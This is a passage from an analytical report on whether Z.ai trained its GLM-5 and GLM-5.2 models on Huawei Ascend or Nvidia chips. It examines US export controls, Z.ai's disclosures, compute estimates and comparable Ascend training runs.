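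Training logs would be better evidence still. They normally record the device type, software versions, speed and faults of a run as it happens, and months of them would be hard to fake convincingly. Z.ai could show them to an outside auditor if it didn't want to publish them.

Other developers publish much of this information. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on a model called Soofi S, gives the chip (Nvidia's B200), the maximum number used (512), the dates of the run (24 March to 13 May) and the total time, about 253,000 chip-hours. Readers can work out from these figures that the team must have paused the run or used fewer chips for much of it, because running all 512 chips without a break for 50 days would have taken about 614,000 chip-hours.

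A developer that used several clusters can also disclose how it divided training among them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the American research institute Ai2 split the training of each of two OLMo 2 model sizes between two clusters, and names the cluster that handled most of the training for each size. A similar breakdown for GLM-5.2 would show whether Z.ai had used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Small projects disclose their hardware too. *Li2SAO* (2026) reports running a modified version of slime on 64 Nvidia A800s to train coding agents.

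The TeleChat developers are the most useful comparison, because they are Chinese and did train on Huawei hardware. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* reports that they used a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips, and describes its network and storage. It also reports that they trained an earlier version on 640 Nvidia A100s. At least one Chinese developer has therefore been willing to disclose using both makes, although Z.ai's position on the Entity List may make it more cautious about disclosing any use of Nvidia chips.

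Z.ai's more recent announcements suggest it may not volunteer this much detail. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Z.ai didn't name the chipmaker for that model or publish figures for speed or power use. Even a single sentence in a stock exchange filing saying which chips Z.ai used to pre-train the GLM-5 base, and which afterwards, would be better evidence than anything now in its technical documents.

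## Does being on the Entity List mean that Z.ai had no Nvidia chips?

No. The listing makes it illegal to send American goods to Z.ai without a licence. It doesn't require Z.ai to give up chips it already owns, and it doesn't clearly stop a cloud company from renting Nvidia hardware to it.

Z.ai had no ordinary way to buy Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 even in 2024, before it was on the Entity List. A US rule of October 2022 had already stopped Nvidia from selling the H100 to anyone in China without a licence, and the H200 and B200, which came out later, were over the rule's limit from the start. Some press reports infer from the listing that Z.ai had no Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrongly describes the listing as cutting Z.ai off from these three chips.

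### What the listing forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added Z.ai to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) adds 11 companies, ten of them from Z.ai's group. These ten are the parent, with "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as aliases, and nine subsidiaries in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

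BIS gave the same one-sentence reason for listing all ten: they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The notice doesn't set out those facts, so outsiders can't tell which research or which military users BIS had in mind. A committee from several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

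The licence requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that this includes a broad class of mostly low-technology consumer goods. BIS reviews applications for Z.ai under a "presumption of denial", so it refuses them unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Buying through a middleman doesn't remove the requirement, which applies whenever a listed company is a party to the deal, whether as purchaser, recipient or end user.

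Z.ai's entries in the notice do not have a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States with American technology. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article from the time, reported that they did. The writer may have confused the notice with BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a second notice published the same day that covers 16 other companies.

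The footnote's absence didn't give Z.ai a way to buy an H100, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. A separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology when they are going to anyone in China. The absence could in theory matter for a weaker chip made in Taiwan, which might fall outside the US rules if too little of it counted as American, but Nvidia seems unlikely to have tested this by selling to a listed company.

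The listing also left some doubt about whether it covered subsidiaries that BIS hadn't named, such as Z.ai's business in Singapore. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) describes. BIS suspended this rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension made little difference to the supply of advanced chips, because since 2023 the chip controls have covered foreign subsidiaries of any company headquartered in China.

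Z.ai responded to the listing in a statement dated 15 January 2025, which Geopolitechs reproduces in full. Z.ai said that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology of large language models. The statement doesn't mention chips, so it doesn't show whether Z.ai had enough of them or who had made them.

### What Nvidia could sell to other Chinese companies

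The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *BIS Imposes New Controls to Limit the Development and Production* that the October 2022 chip rule weighed the effects of advanced computing more expansively than any other export rule since the Cold War.

BIS gives each chip a single score, called total processing performance. The score is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

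Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100, so for about seven months after the H800's launch in March 2023, Chinese companies could lawfully buy a chip nearly as good as the H100, which the rule was meant to deny them.

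BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also introduced a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and a middle band of somewhat weaker chips faced a lighter review. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below all of these limits. Its score is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the middle band begins for most chips, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in that band despite its lower score.

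Nvidia sold the H20 openly in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to do so. The administration changed its policy in July and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits allow the H200 but not the B200. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

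| Period | Best Nvidia AI chips that companies in China could buy | Z.ai's position |
|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2022 | A100 | Could buy |
| Autumn 2022 to October 2023 | A800, and from March 2023 the H800 | Could buy |
| Early 2024 to 15 January 2025 | H20 | Could buy |
| 16 January to April 2025 | H20 | Licence needed, probable refusal |
| April to July 2025 | Nothing as good as the H20 without a licence | Licence needed, probable refusal |
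| From August 2025 | H20, with a licence | Licence needed, probable refusal |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | Licence needed, probable refusal |

For the first three months, the listing cut off Z.ai's access to the H20, which its Chinese competitors could still buy freely. After that, it mattered mainly when the US relaxed the rules for other Chinese buyers. The January 2026 rule changed how BIS reviews applications to sell chips to China in general, but the presumption of denial for Z.ai is a separate requirement. Z.ai is still on the Entity List in December 2026, so looser rules for other Chinese buyers don't by themselves allow Nvidia to sell to it.

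The Chinese government has made Nvidia chips harder to buy too. In July 2025, soon after the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and later discouraged companies from ordering it. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Chinese customs officers held up H200 shipments in January 2026, before the government approved some purchases by big companies.

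These limits give Z.ai a political reason to use Huawei chips, or at least to be seen using them. But they are weak evidence about GLM-5.2, because they restricted new purchases and most of them came late. The H200 decision came too late to affect pre-training of the shared base, which Z.ai finished in January 2026. Policy changes by either government after June can't have affected GLM-5.2 at all.

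### Chips bought before the listing

The licence requirement applies to exporting an item, re-exporting it from another country, or transferring it within a country. A chip already running in Z.ai's server room on 16 January 2025 was not being exported or transferred, so the company could keep using it. The notice also allowed shipments already on their way that day to go ahead if they arrived within about a month. Z.ai would need a licence for American spare parts. That requirement could gradually degrade an old cluster but wouldn't disable it.

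Z.ai had access to Nvidia chips before the listing. The paper on GLM-130B, a language model that Tsinghua and Z.ai released in August 2022, describes a training run on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, or 768 chips. That cluster would be small for GLM-5, and the paper doesn't establish that Z.ai owned it.

Z.ai also appears to have bought a good deal of hardware while Nvidia's better chips were still on sale in China. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the prospectuses of Z.ai and its rival MiniMax, notes that some of Z.ai's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 came from suppliers of "computing hardware". This is consistent with Z.ai's accounts, which show long-term assets, including equipment, rising from RMB62 million at the end of 2022 to RMB997 million a year later. Depreciation on property and equipment then rose from RMB64 million in 2023 to RMB270 million in 2024.

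If Z.ai had spent the whole increase of about RMB930 million on H800 servers, it would have bought about 3,100 chips, assuming a price of RMB300,000 per chip, including its share of the server. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since long-term assets also include other things and the price is a guess.

A cluster of that size could have been enough to pre-train GLM-5. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly twice as much computation. If Z.ai had matched DeepSeek's efficiency, pre-training GLM-5 on 2,048 H800s would have taken about four months.

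But the accounts don't give the make of the hardware. Huawei was also selling Ascend chips in 2023, and Z.ai could have bought those, or a mix of Ascend and Nvidia chips.

### Renting from Chinese cloud companies

Z.ai could also have rented Nvidia chips from a Chinese cloud company that wasn't on the Entity List. Such a company could lawfully buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and it didn't have to stop using them when the rules changed. Z.ai would send its code and data to the cloud company's servers and get back a trained model, without receiving the chips themselves.

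US law doesn't clearly forbid this. Export controls cover goods, software and technology, and BIS has generally treated computing over a network as a service, so the customer receives no controlled item. The uncertainty comes from the term "end user". If a cloud company bought chips specifically to build a cluster for Z.ai, BIS could argue that Z.ai was already the chips' end user when they were sold, and that the sale needed a licence. The argument is much weaker if the cloud company bought the chips before it had any dealings with Z.ai and rents the same servers to many customers.

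Renting Nvidia chips was common enough in China that organisations openly advertised for it. Reuters found public tenders including one from China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which runs the country's largest academic database, for a three-year cloud account with access to A100s. A company in Inner Mongolia won the contract.

By 2025 Z.ai depended heavily on rented computing. ChinaTalk reports that Z.ai's five largest suppliers that year were all cloud providers, and that every cloud supplier the company disclosed was Chinese. Z.ai warned investors that it relied on outside firms for computing and that disruption or price changes could hurt its business.

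Its accounts separate some of the spending on rented computing:

- **Serving customers:** Z.ai paid RMB12 million in computing fees in 2023, RMB30 million in 2024 and RMB36 million in the first half of 2025 alone.
- **Research and development:** total spending rose from RMB529 million in 2023 to RMB2,195 million in 2024, and was RMB1,595 million in the first half of 2025. The company told investors that computing fees made up "a substantial portion" of this.

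So most of the rented computing probably went into research, including training. The rise in 2024 came before the listing, so the listing can't have started Z.ai's shift from buying towards renting.

Z.ai could have afforded to rent Nvidia chips. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per hour for each H800 when it estimated the cost of V3. At the same price and efficiency, pre-training GLM-5 would have cost about $11 million, or RMB80 million, which is about 5 percent of Z.ai's research spending in the first half of 2025. Failed runs and experiments would have added to the bill, perhaps several times over, but Z.ai could still have afforded it.

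None of this shows what chips the cloud companies used. Chinese providers rent out Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. The list of suppliers is also incomplete, because the five largest accounted for only half of Z.ai's purchases in the first half of 2025. These figures mostly cover the period before Z.ai trained GLM-5, though the way it obtained computing probably didn't change much in six months.

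### Renting in data centres abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. Since October 2023, Z.ai's business in Singapore has needed a licence to buy an H100, because its parent is Chinese. A Singaporean or Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent can often buy one and then rent it to a Chinese customer over the internet. Renting would give Z.ai access to better chips than any Nvidia could sell in China before 2026.

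The legal position is much the same as for renting inside China, except for a warning BIS gave cloud companies in May 2025. BIS said they might need a licence to let a Chinese company train AI models on advanced chips if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training doesn't meet that test. But BIS had listed Z.ai for helping to modernise China's military, and a cautious foreign cloud company might have turned it away for that reason alone.

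The US government has tried to tighten the controls in other ways. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips going to many countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips. The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and even if it had become law that month, it would have been too late to affect GLM-5's pre-training.

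Some Chinese AI developers use foreign cloud suppliers. ChinaTalk found that two of MiniMax's suppliers were based in Singapore and that a third was incorporated in both Singapore and China. There is less evidence of this at Z.ai. Its disclosed cloud suppliers are all Chinese, and it told investors that servers in various parts of China supported its operations. Chinese cloud companies can have data centres abroad, so this doesn't rule out the use of computing abroad, but renting within China fits the evidence better.

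### Smuggled chips

Some Nvidia chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

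BIS advises sellers to watch for signs that a customer may be a smuggler, such as refusing to disclose where its headquarters are or sharing an address with a company on the Entity List. There is no public evidence that Z.ai bought smuggled chips. It could have rented smuggled chips without knowing, since cloud customers don't usually see where the hardware came from.

### Z.ai's statement that it did not rely on American items

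Z.ai addressed this most directly in a statement to investors before its shares began trading in Hong Kong. It said that being on the Entity List had done it no material harm because it "did not rely on any EAR item" from the start of 2022 to June 2025. It also expected no material harm in the near future, as long as Washington didn't extend the restrictions.

The period includes the summer of 2022, when Tsinghua and Z.ai trained GLM-130B on Nvidia A100s. Because Nvidia's advanced chips are subject to the EAR, the statement that Z.ai hadn't relied on any such item seems at first to strongly support the Huawei story. But if it means that Z.ai used no Nvidia chips, it is false, and a company selling shares has good reason to avoid a false statement that anyone can check against a published paper.

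The lawyers probably meant something narrower. Z.ai may have counted only items that it bought or received itself, which would exclude computing on somebody else's chips. Or it may have used "rely" only for American items that it couldn't have replaced with Chinese ones. Under either reading, Z.ai could have trained its models on rented Nvidia chips throughout the period and still have made the statement in good faith.

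The statement also covers only the period to June 2025, at least six months before Z.ai finished pre-training the base of GLM-5. Elsewhere in the same material, the company says it works with its computing partners to design training infrastructure and can switch quickly between different kinds, but it doesn't name any chipmakers there.

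## Could Ascend chips have trained a model of this size?

Ascend chips could probably have trained a model of this size. By the time Z.ai finished the GLM-5 base in January 2026, Huawei had used them for a training run that needed more computation than GLM-5's, and China Telecom had used them to train a model with more parameters. Z.ai would have needed roughly 10,000 of Huawei's 910B chips for four or five months, and probably a lot of help from Huawei's engineers. Using Ascend chips would also have been risky, because DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on them in 2025 and failed.

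### How much computation the base model needed

Engineers measure training in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per active parameter for every token. Two of them run the token through the model, and the other four work out how each parameter should change. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and *GLM-5* gives a total of 28.5 trillion tokens for the base model, so the computation was about:

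6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The time in days is this number divided by (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400), since a day has 86,400 seconds. The table assumes 30 percent utilisation, which Huawei reported for a similar model. The peak speeds are those usually quoted for 16-bit arithmetic, and the 910B figure is approximate because Huawei sells several versions.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Days with 2,000 chips | Days with 10,000 chips | Days with 100,000 chips |
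|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 412 | 82 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | 750 | 176 | 35 | 4 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 133 | 27 | 3 |

On these figures the 910C is about three-quarters as fast as the H800. Tom's Hardware quotes a lower figure, about 60 percent of an H100, but that is for inference, which depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory.

The estimates in the table are optimistic, partly because the rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation per token as texts get longer. For a model with GLM-5's 80 layers and 64 attention heads, it adds about 13 percent to the computation when texts are 4,000 tokens long. At 128,000 tokens, it adds more than four times the original amount. Z.ai used long texts for only about 5 percent of the tokens, so attention adds roughly a quarter to the computation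 for the whole run. The rule of thumb also leaves out post-training, small experiments, and any work that Z.ai had to repeat after a fault.

Huawei's own measurements are a better guide than the formula. Its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model very close to GLM-5's size, with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, 28.5 trillion tokens would take 226 days, while the formula gives only 137 days for the same number of chips.

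Some of the gap probably comes from how Huawei calculates utilisation. By the simple rule, each chip did about 56 trillion useful FLOPs per second, or 17 to 18 percent of 320 trillion. Huawei's figure of 30 percent presumably also counts attention and other work that the rule leaves out. The chips may also have had a lower peak speed than 320 trillion. The measured speed doesn't depend on the utilisation figure or the peak speed, and at that speed 10,000 chips would need about four and a half months, not 82 days.

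### Why 100,000 chips is an unlikely number

At the speed Huawei measured, the 100,000 910Bs in the widely repeated story would have finished the training in two weeks. It's hard to see why Z.ai would have assembled such a large cluster for a two-week run. If each chip had cost only RMB50,000, the total would have been RMB5 billion, about three times what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of 2025. Renting would have been cheaper, but some provider would still have needed 100,000 connected chips.

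It would also have been very hard to keep that many chips busy. Huawei used 128 chips to hold each copy of its model, and divided the chips into 16 groups that each held some of the layers. Text passes through the groups in order, in small portions, so the later groups are idle at the start of each training step and the earlier groups are idle at the end. The more portions each copy handles per step, the smaller the share of time the chips spend idle.

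With 16 groups and *m* portions, the idle share is 15 / (*m* + 15). Huawei reported 18.98 percent for this basic arrangement, which implies 64 portions. It then gave each group two separate slices of the model instead of one, which changes the formula to 15 / (2*m* + 15) and lowers the idle share to 10.49 percent.

Huawei's cluster held about 48 copies of the model, while 100,000 chips would hold about 780. If those 780 copies split the same amount of text per step, each would get only four portions, and the chips would be idle about 65 percent of the time. Z.ai could have used more text per step, but beyond a certain point, adding text improves each update less and less. It could also have divided the layers among fewer groups of chips, but each chip would then need to hold more of the model.

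So the figure of 100,000 chips is probably wrong, at least as the size of the cluster that trained GLM-5. Z.ai could still have used Ascend chips, since 10,000 would have been enough.

### Earlier large training runs on Ascend

The largest well-documented run, measured by computation, is described in *Pangu Ultra*, which Huawei published in April 2025. The model has 135 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 1.5 times as much as GLM-5's base model. The run used 8,192 Ascend chips, and Huawei reported utilisation of more than 50 percent. If the chips were 910Bs, the run would have taken about three months.

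The main danger Huawei describes in this run came from the model's depth. Models with many layers are prone to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that sometimes damage the model permanently. Huawei's model had 94 layers, and the team prevented spikes by changing the parameters' starting values and how it scaled the numbers passing between layers. Loss spikes can also occur on Nvidia chips.

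A dense model is easier to train efficiently than a mixture-of-experts model like GLM-5, because it gives every chip the same large, regular multiplications. Pangu Ultra MoE is therefore a closer comparison. Utilisation fell from over 50 percent for the dense model to 30 percent for Pangu Ultra MoE, which gives an idea of how much harder it was to train efficiently. Huawei reports that Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. But the paper's abstract gives the utilisation and number of chips, not the number of training tokens, so the result is weaker evidence that Huawei could keep up this speed for as long as GLM-5 needed.

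Huawei had an interest in showing that its chips work, and it had the engineers who designed them. Neither paper shows that a customer could get the same results.

There is one good example of a customer training models of this size on Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes three mixture-of-experts models from China Telecom, with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1,119 billion parameters. The company trained all three on Ascend from start to finish, using 8,192 devices for the largest. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, falls between the two larger models. The report came out in December 2025, a month before Z.ai finished its base model, so the necessary software existed at about the right time. But China Telecom had a great deal of help, and many of the report's authors work for Huawei. The report also doesn't give the number of training tokens or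 the overall utilisation.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Ascend chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 8,192 | Over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion | — | About 6,000 | 30% |
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest | December 2025 | 1,119 billion | — | — | 8,192 | — |
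| GLM-5 base, for comparison | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | Unknown | Unknown |

China Telecom used MindSpore, the framework named in the GLM-5 story, so MindSpore could handle a model of this size. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE with Megatron, through its own MindSpeed library. Z.ai already used Megatron for reinforcement learning, so this route would have been easier for it than MindSpore.

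Z.ai's only confirmed large project on Ascend is its image generator, GLM-Image. It combines a 9-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter image decoder, which makes it less than a fortieth the size of GLM-5. A model that small fits on a few chips, and a team can train it without solving most of the problems that Huawei and China Telecom describe. But GLM-Image shows that Z.ai had Ascend hardware, staff who could use it, and a working relationship with Huawei.

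### What made training on Ascend difficult

When Huawei began training Pangu Ultra MoE, utilisation was only 18.9 percent. Huawei raised it to 30 percent by solving several problems, most of which also arise on Nvidia chips. But Nvidia's customers can usually start from software that others have already tuned.

**Communication between chips.** In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts. Each token has to travel to the chips holding its eight chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. Chips exchange data much faster within a server than between servers, so Huawei split the exchange into two steps. Matching chips in different servers first share their tokens, and each server then distributes the tokens its own experts need among its chips. Huawei also scheduled transfers to run while the chips were calculating, so 95 percent of the communication time overlapped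 with calculation. Liu and colleagues did something similar and cut expert traffic from 30 to 5 percent of communication time.

**Memory.** Training stores extra numbers for each parameter, so each parameter often takes up about 16 bytes of memory. That comes to 12,000 gigabytes for a model of GLM-5's size, enough to fill 186 processors with 64 gigabytes each before they store any intermediate results. Huawei saved space by discarding results that were quick to recalculate and moving others to the host computer's memory until the chips needed them. These changes raised utilisation from 18.9 to 21.9 percent.

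**Load balance among experts.** Some experts receive more tokens than others, and every chip has to wait for the busiest one. Huawei tried limiting how many tokens each expert could take and letting the extra ones skip it. But the 718-billion-parameter model dropped about 8 percent of tokens, and in tests on a smaller model the method made predictions worse. Huawei decided to keep every token and instead used software that predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load. This improved utilisation by about a tenth.

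Chips waste time when software routines are missing or slow. For example, a chip may have to start thousands of tiny tasks and write the results to memory after each one. Huawei wrote new routines that combine several operations into one. It also reduced delays in the ordinary processors that send work to the Ascend chips, which raised utilisation more than the new routines did.

China Telecom had another problem that would have been hard for an outsider to diagnose. Before one large run, the model learned differently on Ascend than on another make of chip, even with the same data and starting parameters. The engineers compared the numbers at each stage and found that the two software frameworks applied weight decay, a small regular shrinking of the parameters, differently. If they hadn't checked, they could have spent months training a worse model without knowing why.

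The other problem was a power-saving feature that slows Ascend chips down when their tasks are very short. Mixture-of-experts training involves many short tasks, so the chips kept slowing down during the run. The team changed the chips' firmware, which made training on 4,096 devices 25 to 30 percent faster. A customer couldn't easily have made this change without Huawei's help.

### DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend

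DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence that a capable lab could fail at training on Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites August 2025 reports that DeepSeek had not completed a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend, even with Huawei engineers on site. The company reportedly blamed unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and gaps in CANN, Huawei's low-level software. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

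Chinese reporting partly supports this account. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates an article by Zhou Xinyu of the technology outlet 36Kr, who reported that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider told Zhou that the company was having to adapt to different chips at the time. Zhou also attributes the delay of V4, DeepSeek's next major model, partly to moving its training framework from Nvidia to Ascend.

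Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither specifies which stage of training failed. R2 was the planned successor to a reasoning model, so the trouble may have been in reinforcement learning rather than pre-training. Even so, Huawei had published both Pangu papers by the end of May, so its success with its own models evidently didn't mean another lab could adapt its own design and software to Ascend within a few months.

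DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and news outlets disagreed about which chips it had used:

- Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model.
- Quartz (2026) wrote that nobody knew how much of the training had relied on Huawei chips and how much on Nvidia's, though Huawei had acknowledged that its processors played a role.
- AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article, reported that Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models.

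Huawei's statement, as AI Proem reports it, is the most specific of these, and Huawei had every reason to claim as much as it truthfully could. It would surely have said so if Ascend chips had done all the pre-training for both models, which used more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had been working on the move to Ascend for many months by then, so the omission is a reason to doubt that Z.ai managed an entirely Huawei-based run by January.

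### Post-training DeepSeek V4 on Huawei chips

The Shenzhen government announced in mid-2026 that a group including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The group had updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, not just a small add-on. Tom's Hardware was sceptical and pointed out that the announcement gave no benchmarks, no running time, and no figure for how efficiently the group had used the chips. It also noted that post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training.

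The group's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), provided some of this information in July. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute led the work, which taught the models to solve operations research problems, such as scheduling and planning deliveries. Training V4-Pro with the available open-source software gave utilisation of 11.67 percent, which the team raised to 34.22 percent. After the training, V4-Pro averaged 77.33 percent on the team's operations research tests, up from 70.16 percent.

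An outside lab might have faced something close to the starting figure of about 12 percent utilisation. At that rate, the formula gives more than 200 days to train GLM-5's base on 10,000 910Bs, compared with 82 days at 30 percent. The comparison is inexact because V4-Pro has a more complicated design, but a lab that simply installed the public software would probably have found training disappointingly slow.

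In one long run that the team describes in detail, it trained V4-Flash for 800 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. That is at most 0.84 billion tokens, and GLM-5's base model was trained on about 34,000 times as many. The run finished without an error, which is good evidence that the software worked but weak evidence that a cluster could run reliably for months.

The team used 128 "910C NPUs" with 64 gigabytes of memory each for this run, spread across eight servers. Each of the 910C's two dies has 64 gigabytes, so the team apparently counted dies, which would mean the run used only 64 complete chips. This could matter for the Shenzhen announcement and other claims about Ascend clusters, since the same hardware can be reported as 1,000 chips or 2,000, depending on whether dies are counted separately.

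*SLAI T-Rex* also shows that sparse attention, which V4 and GLM-5 both use, would have been one of the hardest parts of GLM-5 to train on Ascend. In sparse attention, an indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter. This involves relatively little arithmetic, but the Shenzhen team found that it took about a quarter of the chips' computing time, most of which was spent fetching scattered data. The team built an AI agent to rewrite slow routines. It made one routine almost 12 times faster, but the most time-consuming sparse-attention routine only about 1.2 times faster.

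Z.ai would have avoided this difficulty for nearly all of GLM-5's pre-training and mid-training. It used ordinary attention for both stages, then switched the model to sparse attention by training it on about 23 billion more tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the total. Sparse attention would have been a much bigger problem in post-training and in the extra mid-training that produced GLM-5.2.

The Shenzhen team left reinforcement learning for future work, so its results don't show that Ascend could have handled the main part of GLM-5.2's post-training. *Pangu Ultra* is better evidence, because Huawei used reinforcement learning on that model and built a system for doing it on Ascend. But Pangu Ultra is dense, so Huawei didn't have to handle experts or an indexer like GLM-5's.

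The introduction to *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5 among the large mixture-of-experts models whose post-training is closely tied to infrastructure designed for CUDA or for Google's TPU chips, and says there has been much less work on chips like Ascend. The writers may have known no more than Z.ai had published, but they were promoting Ascend, reportedly in partnership with Huawei. If they had believed that Z.ai post-trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips, they would have had good reason to present it as a success for the platform rather than as an example of work on other hardware.

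### Whether Z.ai could have done it

Z.ai would have needed about 9,000 to 15,000 910Bs to pre-train the GLM-5 base in three to five months at the speed Huawei measured. About 4,000 to 6,500 910Cs would have been enough if it could have used them as efficiently. These are large clusters, but Huawei and China Telecom had each used more than 8,000 Ascend devices for a single model. Z.ai relied heavily on rented computing, so it would have needed a cloud provider with that many chips in one place.

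With 10,000 910Bs, a run that ended in January 2026 would also have had to start by about mid-September 2025, only a few weeks after the reports of DeepSeek's failure. Z.ai would have been risking its most important model on a platform that had just proved too difficult for another leading Chinese lab. Huawei could have reduced the risk by lending engineers, as it did for China Telecom, but it had reportedly sent engineers to DeepSeek too.

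GLM-5's design offers only weak clues about whether Z.ai planned to train it on Ascend chips. Before choosing the shape of Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B and found that models with fewer, wider layers trained faster. One design with 61 layers trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. China Telecom also chose a "shallow-and-wide" design, with 61 layers in its largest model. GLM-5 has 80 layers, so its shape wasn't ideal for Ascend, but it uses a compressed form of attention that Huawei found well suited to its chips. Z.ai had good reasons unrelated to Huawei for both choices, since extra layers can help a model reason and compressed attention saves memory on any chip.

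Renting Nvidia chips in China would have been much easier, since Z.ai's engineers already knew the software. A shortage of Nvidia chips, a good offer from Huawei, or political pressure might still have led Z.ai to choose Ascend. The technical obstacles were serious, but other developers had overcome most of them by the end of 2025, so they don't rule out the claim about pre-training. It is less plausible that GLM-5.2 was trained entirely on Huawei chips, because Z.ai would also have needed to get large-scale reinforcement learning with sparse attention working well on Ascend by June 2026. A month later, the Shenzhen team still described post-training on such chips as underexplored.

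## Can Chinese chips serve the model, and are there enough of them?

Chinese chips can serve GLM-5.2, though Z.ai hasn't published the figures needed to check how cheaply they do it. Supply is the bigger problem. Z.ai ran short of computing power in early 2026. Huawei can make only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes, because Huawei's manufacturer lacks the best chip-making machines and fast memory is scarce.

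### Fitting the model on one server

Z.ai's engineers fit GLM-5 on a single Ascend server by storing most of its parameters in four bits each. GLM-5.2 has the same stated parameter count, so it should fit the same way.

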